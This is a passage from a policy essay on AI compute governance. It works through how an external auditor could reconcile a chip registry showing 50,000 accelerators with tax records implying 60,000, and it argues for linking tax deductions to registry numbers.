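Some AI companies will soon have outside auditors, but those auditors probably won't check compute use. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the published deadlines concerns compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest chip owners, are not among the six. An auditor already working inside a company could still be well placed to check its compute declarations, if the company or a later law added that to the job.

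### One list shows 50,000 chips and the other 60,000

Suppose an auditor has both a chip registry and the company's tax register for one site. The chip registry lists 50,000 accelerators. The tax register shows $2.25 billion of AI servers, enough for 60,000 accelerators at $37,500 each. The difference is 10,000 accelerators, or $375 million.

The auditor can infer that the two records measure different things or that one of them is wrong. If 10,000 working chips are missing from the registry, they could do at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the speed used in the first section. But the auditor does not yet have evidence that the missing chips exist.

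The first thing to check is the price. If the company paid $45,000 per accelerator instead of $37,500, then $2.25 billion bought exactly 50,000 and nothing is missing. Several other innocent causes are possible:

| Possible cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The cost includes network equipment | Itemised invoices |
| The registry counts some two-GPU "superchips" as one chip | Model names and quantities on the invoices |
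| Some chips are in a warehouse or at another site | Delivery notes and registry entries for other sites |
| The company sold chips but their cost stayed in a pooled account | Bills of sale and the buyer's registry entries |
| Some chips failed | Repair and return records |

Some of these could explain the whole gap. If 10,000 of the registry's entries were superchips, for example, the site would hold 60,000 GPUs and both records would be right. Others, such as network equipment, could explain only part of it. By the third section's figures, network equipment adds about 13% to server costs, or $240 million here, which would leave about 3,500 chips unexplained.

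Failures would explain even fewer missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 60,000 would lose 270 chips a year, so a company that blamed failures for 10,000 missing chips would need very good repair records to support the claim.

The auditor should next ask for the invoices and packing lists, which can replace the price-based estimate with an actual count. If they list 60,000 chips, the auditor can look up the serial numbers of the missing 10,000 in the registry. Some may be registered to another site or owner, which the auditor can confirm with that owner or by signal timing.

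If the chipmaker's records also show 60,000 chips delivered, two sources differ from the registry. The registry could still be right, because both sources count chips the company has received, and it may have since sold some.

For any chips still missing, the auditor can look at the site's electricity use. At about a kilowatt each, 60,000 chips would need 60 megawatts and 50,000 would need 50. If the meter regularly shows close to 60, the extra chips may be at the site but unregistered. If it never goes much above 50, they are probably somewhere else, switched off or gone. Then it would be worth sending someone to count the machines and asking the company in writing where each missing chip is, by serial number.

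### Would a registry make tax records redundant?

If a chip registry worked well, a verifier would rarely need to look at a tax return. The registry would keep an up-to-date list of every chip's model, owner and site, whereas a tax audit can finish years after a training run. Its operator could demand invoices and packing lists under the registry's own law, without going through the IRS. It would also be odd to have sellers report serial numbers to the IRS if the numbers were useful only once the IRS passed them to another agency.

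Tax records also share the main weakness of export documents, which is that an accurate document may not show that the chips have since moved. Checking several documents doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same invoice.

The best argument for keeping tax records as a cross-check is that the registry doesn't exist yet, and companies already own more than 20 million frontier AI chips. A registry that started in 2027 would depend on owners and chipmakers to declare older chips, and the asset registers behind tax returns would be one of the few ways to find owners who hadn't declared theirs. This matters most inside the US, where the Chip Security Act wouldn't apply and owners have no general duty to register their chips.

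Cross-checking the registry against tax records would also remain useful once the registry was running. A company might leave chips out of the registry to hide them, but a profitable company would still want to deduct their cost. In the combined case, the auditor noticed the 10,000 chips only because somebody had claimed a tax deduction for them.

Congress could make that incentive stronger by allowing the deduction only for accelerators with a registry number. A profitable company that left 10,000 accelerators off the registry would then lose $78.75 million in tax savings. The claim form for the carbon capture credit similarly has a field for the site's EPA reporting number. The IRS would only have to confirm that the accelerators' numbers were genuine and belonged to the taxpayer, which it could do by looking them up in the registry, without showing anyone the company's return.

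This would probably be a better use of the tax system than a full chip schedule, because the technical details would stay with people who understand chips. Like the deduction, it would put little pressure on developers with large losses and none on government laboratories.
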